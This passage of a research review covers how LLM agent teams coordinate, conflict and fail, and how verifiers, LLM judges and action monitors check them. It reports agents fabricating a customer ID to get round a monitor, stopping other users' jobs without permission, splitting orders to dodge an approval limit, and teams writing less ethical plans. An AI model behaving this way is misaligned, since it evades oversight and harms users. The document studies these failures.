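The parts require, in order, that earlier tasks are finished, that the robots have the necessary skills, that they have enough energy with some in reserve, that the timing works, that no other robot has reserved the same equipment, and that a repair does not change unaffected work. SMART-LLM leaves the same skills test to its language model. If no proposal passes, the system makes no new commitment for now.

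In 30 simulated runs of a construction project with about 200 tasks, the system made no invalid commitments, compared with an average of 26.7 per run without the verifier. The zero is largely a result of the design, because the simulation counts violations of much the same rules that the verifier enforces. The robots still completed only 92% of the tasks on average, and Tang and colleagues don't claim that the checks ensure completion. In a larger project with about 330 tasks, the checks took 150 of the 154 seconds that the software spent on decisions.

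This approach tests whether the robots can carry out the next step, given what the record contains. Tang and colleagues assume that the record is never too optimistic, for example about how much energy a robot has left. The approach also takes the list of tasks as given, so it can't detect that the list omits switching off the lamp.

### LLM judges and shared misreadings

Many requirements are too vague for a program to test, so developers have a language model judge the plan. If the requirement is "dimly lit", an LLM judge can flag a lamp that is still on, even if no specification mentions the lamp. Dantas and colleagues report that in one study of household robot plans, judges found up to 90% of the errors, and up to 100% of the problems they flagged were real. But they note that such judges offer no formal guarantee, and that a model that writes an unsafe plan may defend it when asked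 to criticise it.

The risk is greatest when the planner and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose each overlooks the nut allergy in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it in 1% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both overlook it in 10% of cases, and the judge catches none of the planner's oversights.

The generic judge in Xu and colleagues' experiment used the same model as the worker agents, GPT-4o mini, and it passed every wrong result in the hard programming tasks. This is consistent with the judge sharing the workers' mistakes, but the model may also have been too weak to judge the code. The judge also saw only the instructions for each subtask, so it couldn't detect anything the planner had left out of them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the judge's model and its context one at a time.

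More structured instructions can make judges much more reliable. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a system called ProvenanceGuard that examines each action before an agent takes it. It has three stages:

1. It checks whether the chosen tool serves some part of the user's request. An agent told to request $30 from Daniel should not use a tool that sends him money.
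2. It checks whether it can trace every detail, such as the amount and the recipient, to the request or to earlier results.
3. It checks whether the request has other reasonable interpretations. If the user said only to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it, reject it or ask what to do, so paying it would be an unjustified assumption.

If an action fails a check at any stage, ProvenanceGuard can block it and ask the user. The researchers tested it with 11 language models on two sets of agent transcripts. An ordinary LLM judge wrongly handled 44.3% of the transcripts with misaligned actions in one set and 32.4% in the other. ProvenanceGuard reduced these figures to 2.1% and 18.7%. It also interrupted 13.0% of the runs in which the agent had completed its task successfully, compared with 31.2% for the LLM judge.

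Of all these methods, ProvenanceGuard comes closest to testing whether the agent is pursuing the intended goal. It can detect when a request leaves the goal open and ask the user to decide, though it can't determine what the user wants by itself. However, each check starts from a proposed action. If a plan turns on the TV but omits the lamp, there is no lamp action to check, and the request to turn on the TV is clear. To catch such omissions, a system would also have to check the request for parts that no action serves.

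### What remains unverifiable

Simulating one finished plan is easy, as the lamp example shows. Proving that an agent will behave correctly in every situation it might encounter is much harder. A room with 3 on-off facts has 8 possible states, but one with 30 has over a billion. Dantas and colleagues found that systems using these exhaustive checks handled plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic software task can take hundreds.

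Many agents also choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check beforehand, and a monitor can only check each action as it comes up. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, they tried others, such as making up a customer's identification number. The study used two fairly small models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures, but it shows that an agent can fail at its task even when each step is safe.

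For a team of agents, one might also want to prove that two workers can always make sure the party has a safe cake, whatever the other agents do. If every agent can see the full state of the system, an algorithm can settle such questions in a reasonable time. But LLM agents usually can't see one another's internal reasoning. Dantas and colleagues point out that when agents have incomplete information and remember everything they have observed, the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Researchers can still prove things about particular teams, but the two multi-agent studies in the review avoided the problem by treating the whole team as a single machine.

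## Conflicts between agents over goals, tasks and resources

Treating a team as a single machine leaves out conflicts between its members. Agiollo and Omicini state that LLM coordinators avoid such conflicts, but they support this only by citing the papers on CoELA, SMART-LLM and MechAgents. CoELA has no coordinator that could prevent a conflict, SMART-LLM's robots have no goals of their own that could conflict, and the MechAgents paper gives no count of conflicts.

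For future systems, Agiollo and Omicini propose storing agents' desires as vectors and detecting conflicts from the distances between them, which would be faster than symbolic reasoning. They didn't test this, and it isn't obvious what distance would indicate a conflict. If two families' agents both want the same hall at three o'clock, their desires are almost identical, but only one family can have the hall. If one agent wants the hall and the other wants a cake, the vectors are far apart, but the desires don't conflict.

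### What agents can disagree about

Agents can conflict over tasks, resources, instructions or the interests of their principals, meaning the people or organisations they act for. Each kind needs a different remedy:

| Conflict over | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Two worker agents both order a cake | A list of who does what |
| Resources | The hall and the magician together cost more than the budget | A priority between them |
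| Principals' interests | Two families' agents want the same hall | A compromise between the families |
| Instructions | The system prompt limits spending to $300, and another agent asks for a $400 magician | A rule about which instruction counts |

Real cases can combine these kinds of conflict. Two families that want the same hall are also competing for a resource, and their agents can't work out from a list of tasks which family should give way.

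### Robots that want the same goal

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) studied conflicts over tasks in teams without a coordinator. Each team had two to six simulated robots and the same number of goal squares on a 20-by-20 grid, and each robot had to reach a different goal. The team's time was the number of steps until the last robot arrived.

Each robot had its own copy of the same language model. The model received the positions of the robots, goals and obstacles, along with a table of distances, and ranked the goals. The robots exchanged these rankings once. When several robots picked the same goal, each one separately named the robot that should have it:

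1. If they all named the same robot, it took the goal and the others turned to their next choices.
2. If they disagreed, they waited one step and tried again, with the candidates in reverse order.
3. If they disagreed again, they waited another step and the software picked a winner at random.

All the robots in a conflict received the same score. Let aⱼ be the number of steps robot j needs to reach the contested goal, and bᵢ the number robot i needs to reach its next choice. If everyone names robot j, the score is

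u = −max(aⱼ, bᵢ for every other robot i)

This is the negative of the time the slowest robot needs. A disagreement adds a penalty, which is larger if any robot claims the goal for itself.

In the paper's worked example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The penalties are 6 and 3 steps, which gives these scores:

| | Robot 2 names robot 1 | Robot 2 names itself |
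|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 names itself | −8 | −10 |
| Robot 1 names robot 2 | −11 | −5 |

Robot 1 is closer to G, but the team finishes sooner if robot 2 goes there, because robot 2 would need eight steps to reach H. Sinishaw and colleagues compared the models' choices with a simple rule that always favours the robot with the lowest number. Under this rule, robot 1 would go to G and the team would need eight steps instead of five. The team would lose the same three steps if the two robots agreed to send robot 1 to G.

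Sinishaw and colleagues therefore measured the quality of each decision as well as agreement. Their quality score is 1 for the best outcome, −1 for the worst, and 0 for the worst Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, possibly random, in which no robot could do better by changing only its own. In the example, the worst equilibrium averages −8.75, so agreeing on robot 1 scores only 0.2.

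### Why agreement wasn't enough

Seven open models each played 500 trials on 100 maps, producing 8,511 conflicts. Of these, 98% were over goals rather than the next square to enter, and 82% involved just two robots.

| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Mean quality | Steps with simple rule | Steps with models' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.98 | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.94 | 14.37 | 13.74 |
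| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.94 | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.80 | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.80 | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 0.48 | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 0.29 | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment averaged 13.17 steps. A greedy method that matched robots to their nearest goals without a language model averaged 16.11. These averages leave out trials unfinished after 100 steps. There were 9 such trials with the models' choices and 37 with the greedy method.

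Every model was faster on average than the simple rule, but agreement didn't predict speed very well. Qwen2.5-VL agreed more often than Phi-4 but took about one step longer, because its initial rankings led to 1,497 conflicts, more than twice as many as with either Gemma model. The robots were good at deciding who should get a contested goal, but too many of them had initially picked the same one. Good rankings also explain most of Gemma 4 12B's success. With the simple rule, it already needed two fewer steps than the greedy method, and its own choices saved only another 0.28 steps.

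The high agreement is also less surprising given that the robots used identical models at the least random setting, with prompts that differed only in which robot was answering. The prompts listed the costs and scores, so the team's goal was explicit. A short program that picked the highest-scoring agreement and had a rule for ties would always agree with a copy of itself. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test such a program, so their results don't show that resolving these conflicts required a language model.

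Naming a winner suits identical models because they only have to give the same answer. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a study of about 53,000 games, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues found that some models coordinated well with copies of themselves when both had to choose the same action, but not when they had to choose different ones. Knowing that the other player is identical doesn't help a model decide which of them should take which action.

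A small difference between agents can help them use shared capacity more fully. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared capacity for eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs without extra information, 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different number. Both conditions with numbers used the same 24 numbers, so the gain came from having different ones within a group. Gemini also benefited, while Haiku made the same choice in every condition. A coordinator can create such a difference by giving each worker agent its own task.

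### Joint plans and where they break down

The robots shared one score, but agents often draw on the same resources for separate projects. *When Plans Collide*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, studies this with a theory of shared intention by Bratman, whose account of individual planning led to BDI. It divides joint planning into three stages, and agents had trouble with each:

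1. In mutual responsiveness, the agents learn what they need to know about each other. They disclosed too little.
2. In joint plan formation, they commit to one shared plan rather than two parallel ones. They stuck to early proposals made without enough information, or never really planned together.
3. In subplan execution, each agent carries out its part. Some agents abandoned plans they had agreed to in words.

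Single agents could find the best solutions when they worked alone, but pairs consistently failed to reach them.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) gives detailed results for a game of the same kind. Each agent has a private list of projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents each send up to five messages and then buy resources simultaneously. If together they order more of any resource than is available, neither gets any points that round. A game lasts four rounds.

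Yao and colleagues measured how compatible the two agents' goals were with the ratio

M/(V₁ + V₂)

where M is the most the agents can earn together and V₁ and V₂ are the most each could earn if it had the resources to itself. If each could earn 100 points alone but they can earn only 100 between them, the ratio is 0.5. At a ratio of 1, both can have everything they want.

The table shows results for pairs of agents using the same model, averaged over Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Efficiency is the share of the best possible joint reward that the agents earned.

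| Ratio | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Rounds with excess orders, without talk | Rounds with excess orders, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Talking helped at every level of conflict. But even agents with fully compatible goals sometimes ordered too much, because each had several equally good plans and some combinations exceeded the supply. To avoid conflict, the agents therefore had to know each other's plans as well as goals.

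Pairs of different models sometimes did better than two copies of the same model. At a ratio of 0.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% efficiency together, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet 4.5 and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Yao and colleagues think differences in behaviour may have helped, though the advantage shrank when the goals were more compatible.

Some of the missing points reflect a choice about fairness. Yao and colleagues count an equal split as a failure when a different split would have raised the total. Suppose one agent could earn 100 points with all the wood, or each agent could earn 30 with half. The highest total leaves one agent with nothing. The agents could take turns over several rounds, but a user who cares only about the current round might reasonably prefer the 30 points.

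In these games, each agent knows its own projects, and the agreed plan is in the conversation, so both are explicit. The agents can still fail to act on the plan, which can leave both sides with nothing. Agents in Shi and colleagues' games also failed to do what they had announced.

Plans that agents write separately can also work against each other. In a sale described in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the buyer planned to concede on the down payment in return for a higher trade-in allowance, and asked for $7,000. The seller planned to include some accessories and bring the allowance back to $5,000. Each plan made sense alone, but together they only raised the allowance and then lowered it again. Having the agents form such trade plans did not clearly improve efficiency, and repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 gave the same result.

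### Vehicles that share their intentions

A coordinator can compare intentions directly if the agents state them. *Towards Interactive and Learnable Cooperative Driving Automation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CoDrivingLLM, a system for connected self-driving cars. Because the cars share their intentions, Agiollo and Omicini discuss the system separately from coordinators with implicit intentions.

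Suppose one car intends to turn left at a junction and an oncoming car intends to drive straight on. CoDrivingLLM would handle them as follows:

1. Each car observes the vehicles within range and shares what it intends to do.
2. The system identifies the two cars as a conflict pair and describes the conflict in words.
3. An LLM acting as conflict coordinator reads this description together with the traffic rules and suggests an order, perhaps with the oncoming car first.
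4. Each car's own LLM considers this suggestion and its view of the scene, then chooses to slow down, cruise, speed up or change lanes. Conventional control software works out the steering and acceleration.

The system also stores descriptions of scenes, conflicts and decisions, and retrieves the most similar ones in later situations. It therefore has explicit intentions, a coordinator and a memory module, all of which Agiollo and Omicini would want. The intentions can be simple, though, because the coordinator needs to know where a car is going, but not why, to set the order. Human drivers in the simulation share nothing, so the cars have to infer what those drivers will do.

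Fang and colleagues report that adding the conflict coordinator significantly improved how the vehicles interacted. This comparison tests the value of having a coordinator settle conflicts, not the value of stating intentions.

In *Towards Collaborative Intelligence* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each agent keeps a more detailed record of its current goal, its subgoals, the probability of pursuing each subgoal next, and the teammate it would like to handle each one. A trained neural network turns these records into messages for particular teammates. Qiu and colleagues report that sharing intentions reduced coordination errors. An agent that stopped sharing its record would still have it, so a test of sharing wouldn't show what happens when the goal is implicit.

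### One agent per user, or one for everyone

Agents that act for different people may conflict even if each represents its own user well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The paper calls the single agent a coordinator, but it does all the work itself and has no worker agents.

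In one environment, researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs. In another, programmers shared a queue for testing and merging code before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so other patients' appointments had to be moved. The fourth involved group orders and bookings. The users' requests competed, but there was usually a sensible compromise.

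The table shows results for the two Claude models in teams whose agents could message each other. The first two rows give the share of the best achievable value. The third gives the share of urgent patients who got a timely appointment without the displaced patient losing theirs altogether.

| Environment | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
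| Shared budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

This happened even though, in 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the users' agents had sent the request to the agent that made it. But the request was in that agent's context when it acted in only 47% to 67% of these runs, because messages could arrive too late for the agent to read them first. Agents honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it was in their context, and in 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

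Paliskara and colleagues then repeated failed runs with a software rule that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read all its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of these runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers repeated them without the rule. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. A goal in one agent's context can't guide another agent until it reaches that agent's context too, and even then the second agent may not act on it.

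With the shared budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group could score well even when its agents treated a user badly.

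Paliskara and colleagues also added a team lead, a coordinator agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. The lead improved results for every team size. When it had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users did better than the single agent.

Part of the single agent's advantage comes from having every request in one context. But missing information can't explain all of the teams' failures. In clinic cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some patients in time, and for 80% of those patients, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

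### Opposed targets in one company

Agents can have conflicting goals even when they serve the same principal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented shop. One agent manages stock and tries to keep every product available, while another manages cash and tries to keep as little money as possible tied up in stock.

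The stock agent orders three months' supply of a product, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything as critical. When the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. The shop loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and surpluses, while both agents meet their own targets.

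This example is constructed, so it is not evidence of how often agents behave this way, but it shows that two explicit goals can conflict. A manager who read both targets could notice the problem before the first order and set a limit on stock that both agents had to respect. If the targets existed only in activations, the manager would have to infer them from the orders.

### Conflicting instructions

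An agent may also receive conflicting instructions. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied agents whose system prompt conflicted with a user's request or a message from another agent. The system prompt should take priority. For example, if it limits the party planner to $300, the planner should keep to that limit even when a worker agent asks for $400.

The first measurement was how well agents kept to their roles. One language model wrote scoring criteria for each task, and another scored the agent from 1 to 5 on how well it pursued its goal, stayed in its role, kept within its knowledge and obeyed its constraints. The overall score is the average of these four.

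To find where a model responds to a conflict, Wan and colleagues ran it on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the instructions were compatible. They compared the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. One of their three measures adds up the absolute changes:

Δ = ‖A_conflict − A_normal‖₁

Suppose part of the model gives the system prompt a weight of 0.7 and the user's message 0.3 at one token. If a conflict changes these to 0.4 and 0.6, that token contributes 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 to Δ. The other two measures capture changes in the overall pattern and in how the weights are distributed.

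The changes were largest in the middle layers, around layers 19 to 23 in Qwen2.5-7B and 18 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B. Wan and colleagues trained only small additions to these layers, using pairs of answers in which one fit the agent's role better. This raised accuracy on medical questions by 5.6% in AutoGen, a framework for teams of LLM agents.

They conclude that the model settles conflicts between instructions in these layers. However, a change in attention shows only that the layers react to a conflict. It doesn't show that they settle it, or which instruction the model will follow. The method locates a response to two explicit instructions, so it doesn't identify an implicit goal.

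### Whether explicit goals reduced conflict

Most of these experiments gave agents explicit goals, and only some of them had a coordinator:

| Study | Coordinator | Where the agents' goals were |
|---|---|---|
| Sinishaw and colleagues | None | A shared score in every prompt |
| Yao and colleagues | None | Each agent's list of projects |
| Fang and colleagues | An LLM that suggests who goes first | Intentions the vehicles share |
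| Qiu and colleagues | A planning module | A record of goals and subgoals |
| Paliskara and colleagues | A team lead in some versions | Each user's request |
| Wan and colleagues | Depends on the framework | System prompts and messages |

None of these studies compared implicit with explicit goals while keeping everything else the same, so they can neither confirm nor refute Agiollo and Omicini's statement that coordinators avoid conflicts by taking implicit intentions into account. They do show that explicit goals aren't enough to prevent conflicts.

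Paliskara and colleagues came closest to making this comparison in the merge queue, where teams rarely merged the most valuable code first. Teams achieved 97% of the best possible value when the researchers told a team lead and all the agents the release manager's order of priority, and the lead began by dropping the last item. Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead if their agents knew the order. In the clinic, adding three instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the single agent's results.

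These changes made priorities explicit, but they also gave the agents information they may not have had before. An agent that puts a patient on a waiting list may have an implicit goal of booking urgent patients and fail to act on it, or it may consider a waiting list good enough. The instruction would help in both cases.

A cleaner test would give the coordinator the same information at the start of every run and change only what it can read later. Suppose the party planner has one worker agent for food and another for entertainment, and decides on Monday that safe food matters more than the magician. The researchers have it state this priority in every run, then delete the statement from its context in half the runs. On Friday, prices rise and both workers ask for the last $100. If the planner gives the money to the food agent more often when it can still read Monday's priority, the written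 goal helped settle the conflict. If it does so equally often with and without the statement, it either recovered the priority from its earlier orders or would have chosen food anyway. To separate these two explanations, the researchers would also need runs in which the planner had put the magician first.

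## Failures in teams that share one goal

Teams of agents also fail when no agent has an opposing goal. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected full logs of what the agents in such teams wrote and did, and sorted the failures by type. They call the result the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

### What goes wrong most often

Cemri and colleagues started with 150 traces. Human experts read them without a fixed list of categories, noted what had gone wrong and grouped their notes into 14 kinds of failure. To test the definitions, annotators labelled the same traces independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

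κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often two annotators agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94% of labels and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.88, which is the value the annotators reached. A language model then labelled a larger set of traces, with a κ of 0.77 against the human labels. The final figures come from 1,642 traces of seven systems, including MetaGPT and Magentic-One.

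| Category | Share of failures | Failures that involve a lost or misread goal | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Breaking a requirement of the task (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), leaving the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking about something unclear (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), withholding information (0.85%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) |
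| Verification | 23.5% | None directly | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The division into the last two columns is a judgement that Cemri and colleagues don't make themselves. Under this division, about 6% of the failures involve text that went missing or never reached another agent. Another 26% involve an agent that violated the task's requirements, misread the task or drifted away from it. In one case, a user asked ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, for a chess program that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4". The finished program required board coordinates instead.

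The labels don't show how many of these agents could still read the requirement they broke. The agent that programmed the chess moves may have ignored the instruction about notation or received a subtask that left it out. The labels also depend on who applies them. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators chose among four categories derived from MAST, and their agreement on the main category was only 0.62 (multi-rater kappa).

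A failed run may contain errors that didn't cause the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared failed debates between agents with 500 that reached the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but agents held on to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Misreading a task therefore seems most harmful when no agent corrects it.

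### Lost context in open-source systems

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines the complaints of people who build and use these systems. The study began with 22,848 closed issues (problem reports and requests) from 21 projects. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and a manual review reduced these to 944.

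The largest category, with 22.0% of the issues, covers how agents hand over work and in what order they run. Memory and stored state come second, with 14.7%. Both categories include a type called "context loss". In the first category, for example, a PraisonAI user had specified a web domain, but the agents kept using the placeholder example.com. In the second, an Agno user reported that the team's shared context disappeared whenever the next agent took over. Rehman and colleagues count 42 issues of context loss in the memory category, about 4% of the total.

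These figures count reports, not failures per run, and people report only the failures they notice. Users can easily spot a wrong web address, but they may never find out that their cake order didn't mention nuts, especially if the cake happens to be safe.

The Agno case also differs from one in which a coordinator agent leaves something out. A developer can find and repair code that fails to forward text, but when the coordinator's language model writes an incomplete subtask, the software may be working as designed.

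### How a constraint disappears

In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a coordinator agent receives the full task x and writes an instruction d for a worker agent. The coordinator may pass on x unchanged, split it, rephrase it or omit parts. The worker sees d but not x or the coordinator's reasoning.

For the birthday party, this could go wrong as follows:

1. The parent tells the coordinator that one guest can't eat nuts. The requirement is now in the coordinator's context.
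2. The coordinator writes d: "Order a chocolate cake for ten from Hill Street Bakery". Nothing in the system requires every part of x to appear in some subtask.
3. The worker opens the bakery's order form, which offers a vanilla or a hazelnut filling.
4. The worker picks hazelnut. This fits everything in its context.
5. The worker reports, "Chocolate cake for ten ordered". The coordinator compares this with d, finds that they match and marks the subtask as complete.

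The worker couldn't take the allergy into account because the coordinator left it out of d. Let x′ be the same request without the allergy. If the coordinator writes the same d for x and x′, the worker's reply has the same distribution, p(y | d; θ), in both cases. A cautious model might choose vanilla 80% of the time, but it would do so just as often for a party where everybody can eat nuts. A better worker model can be more careful in general, or ask about allergies, but it can't use a fact that d omits.

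The requirement remained explicit in the parent's message throughout. A memory module wouldn't have helped the coordinator, since it hadn't forgotten anything. The worker could have caught the mistake by asking about allergies at step 4, or the coordinator could have caught it by checking the order against x at step 5. MAST lists both failing to ask and failing to check fully as failures.

A constraint can also arrive weakened, for example when "the kitchen must be nut-free" becomes "nut-free if possible". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied this in workflows where one agent's output becomes another's context. The researchers first confirmed that a model with the full context identified the constraint correctly, then varied how it was handed over and found that the handoffs repeatedly weakened it. Checks on whether an action was authorised prevented most forbidden actions, but they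 left the weakened wording unchanged, so any later agent without such a check would still rely on it.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports similar changes from more than 2,500 runs. When agents delegated subtasks, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened instructions such as price ceilings and approval requirements. The researchers also found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. The agents in the study act for separate people or organisations, though these often have the same interests. The researchers don't give a rate for lost constraints.

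### Teams that earn more and comply less

Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested whether dividing work among agents changes how well a model follows its developer's guidelines. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), they gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model.

Ten of the tasks were consultancy jobs, each modelled on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company or individual. One client was a bank that wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its data showed that poorer households and some minority communities brought in the most money, because they often refinanced or paid late. A language model graded each proposal on business value and on "ethics", meaning how well the proposal followed the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The other two were programming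 jobs. One was to recommend news articles from a collection in which the false ones attracted more readers, and the other was to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Opus 4.5 figures come from adding up the coefficients that Shen and colleagues report.

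| Tasks | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In one run for the bank, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team suggested looking for customers in areas where households earn less than $45,000, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. The team scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

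Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the consultancy gap for Opus 4.1. Without the refusals, the gap falls from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals and also found the teams' less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

Shen and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that constraints tended to disappear when nobody wrote them into a subtask. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. Some agents that objected got no reply, and other agents then left them out of later emails. In one news run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and did not mention the conflict.

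This explanation fits the results, but the researchers reached it by reading transcripts and didn't test it by adding or removing constraints. The consultancy tasks also differ from the cake order because the client never asked for an ethical proposal. That standard comes from the model's training, so every agent in the team has it in its weights. But an agent can apply the standard only if it can tell that the standard matters, and an agent that sees a table of refinancing revenue without any information about the customers may not be able to tell.

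### When safety is nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied the two programming tasks further, with five Claude models. The basic team has a project manager (the coordinator agent) and eight coders that can't message one another. The manager splits the program into eight parts and gives one to each coder. All of them can read the shared files and run the code.

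In the sepsis task, the team has to write a program that decides for each patient whether to treat or discharge them. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It can't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so it would have to treat at least 27. Even without a single false alarm, this costs

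(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445

per patient. Within the budget, the program could treat 14 patients, which is half of the sepsis cases at best. Somebody has to decide which target gives way, and the task description doesn't settle it.

Single agents mostly exceeded the budget, while teams tended to miss more patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams' detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than single agents'. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

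Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have described in bystanders who don't help because somebody else could. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, each of these happened less often in teams than with single agents. Some coders noticed the problem and said that another agent should deal with it or that it didn't need fixing, while others said nothing.

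The researchers then changed the team in several ways:

- In a group chat, all nine agents could discuss how their parts fitted together.
- In reviews, another coder, a special reviewer or the manager had to approve each part. Some reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- A safety lead was one coder whose job was to make the finished system safe, with permission to change any file.
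- In a safety document, the manager wrote down what the whole system had to achieve before splitting up the work, and every coder received a copy.

The table gives the average gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points. For the sepsis task, it also shows how much of the gain disappears after statistically controlling for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Change | Sepsis: gain | Sepsis: part linked to testing, noticing and fixing | News: gain |
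|---|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

None of the reviews reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't work reliably either. Giving that responsibility to one coder worked for most models on the sepsis task.

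The 84% is good evidence, but not proof, that diffusion of responsibility matters in the sepsis task. The researchers randomly assigned the team designs but not whether agents tested the program, so whatever made a run careful could have improved both the testing and the score. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every positive label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that figure wasn't statistically significant.

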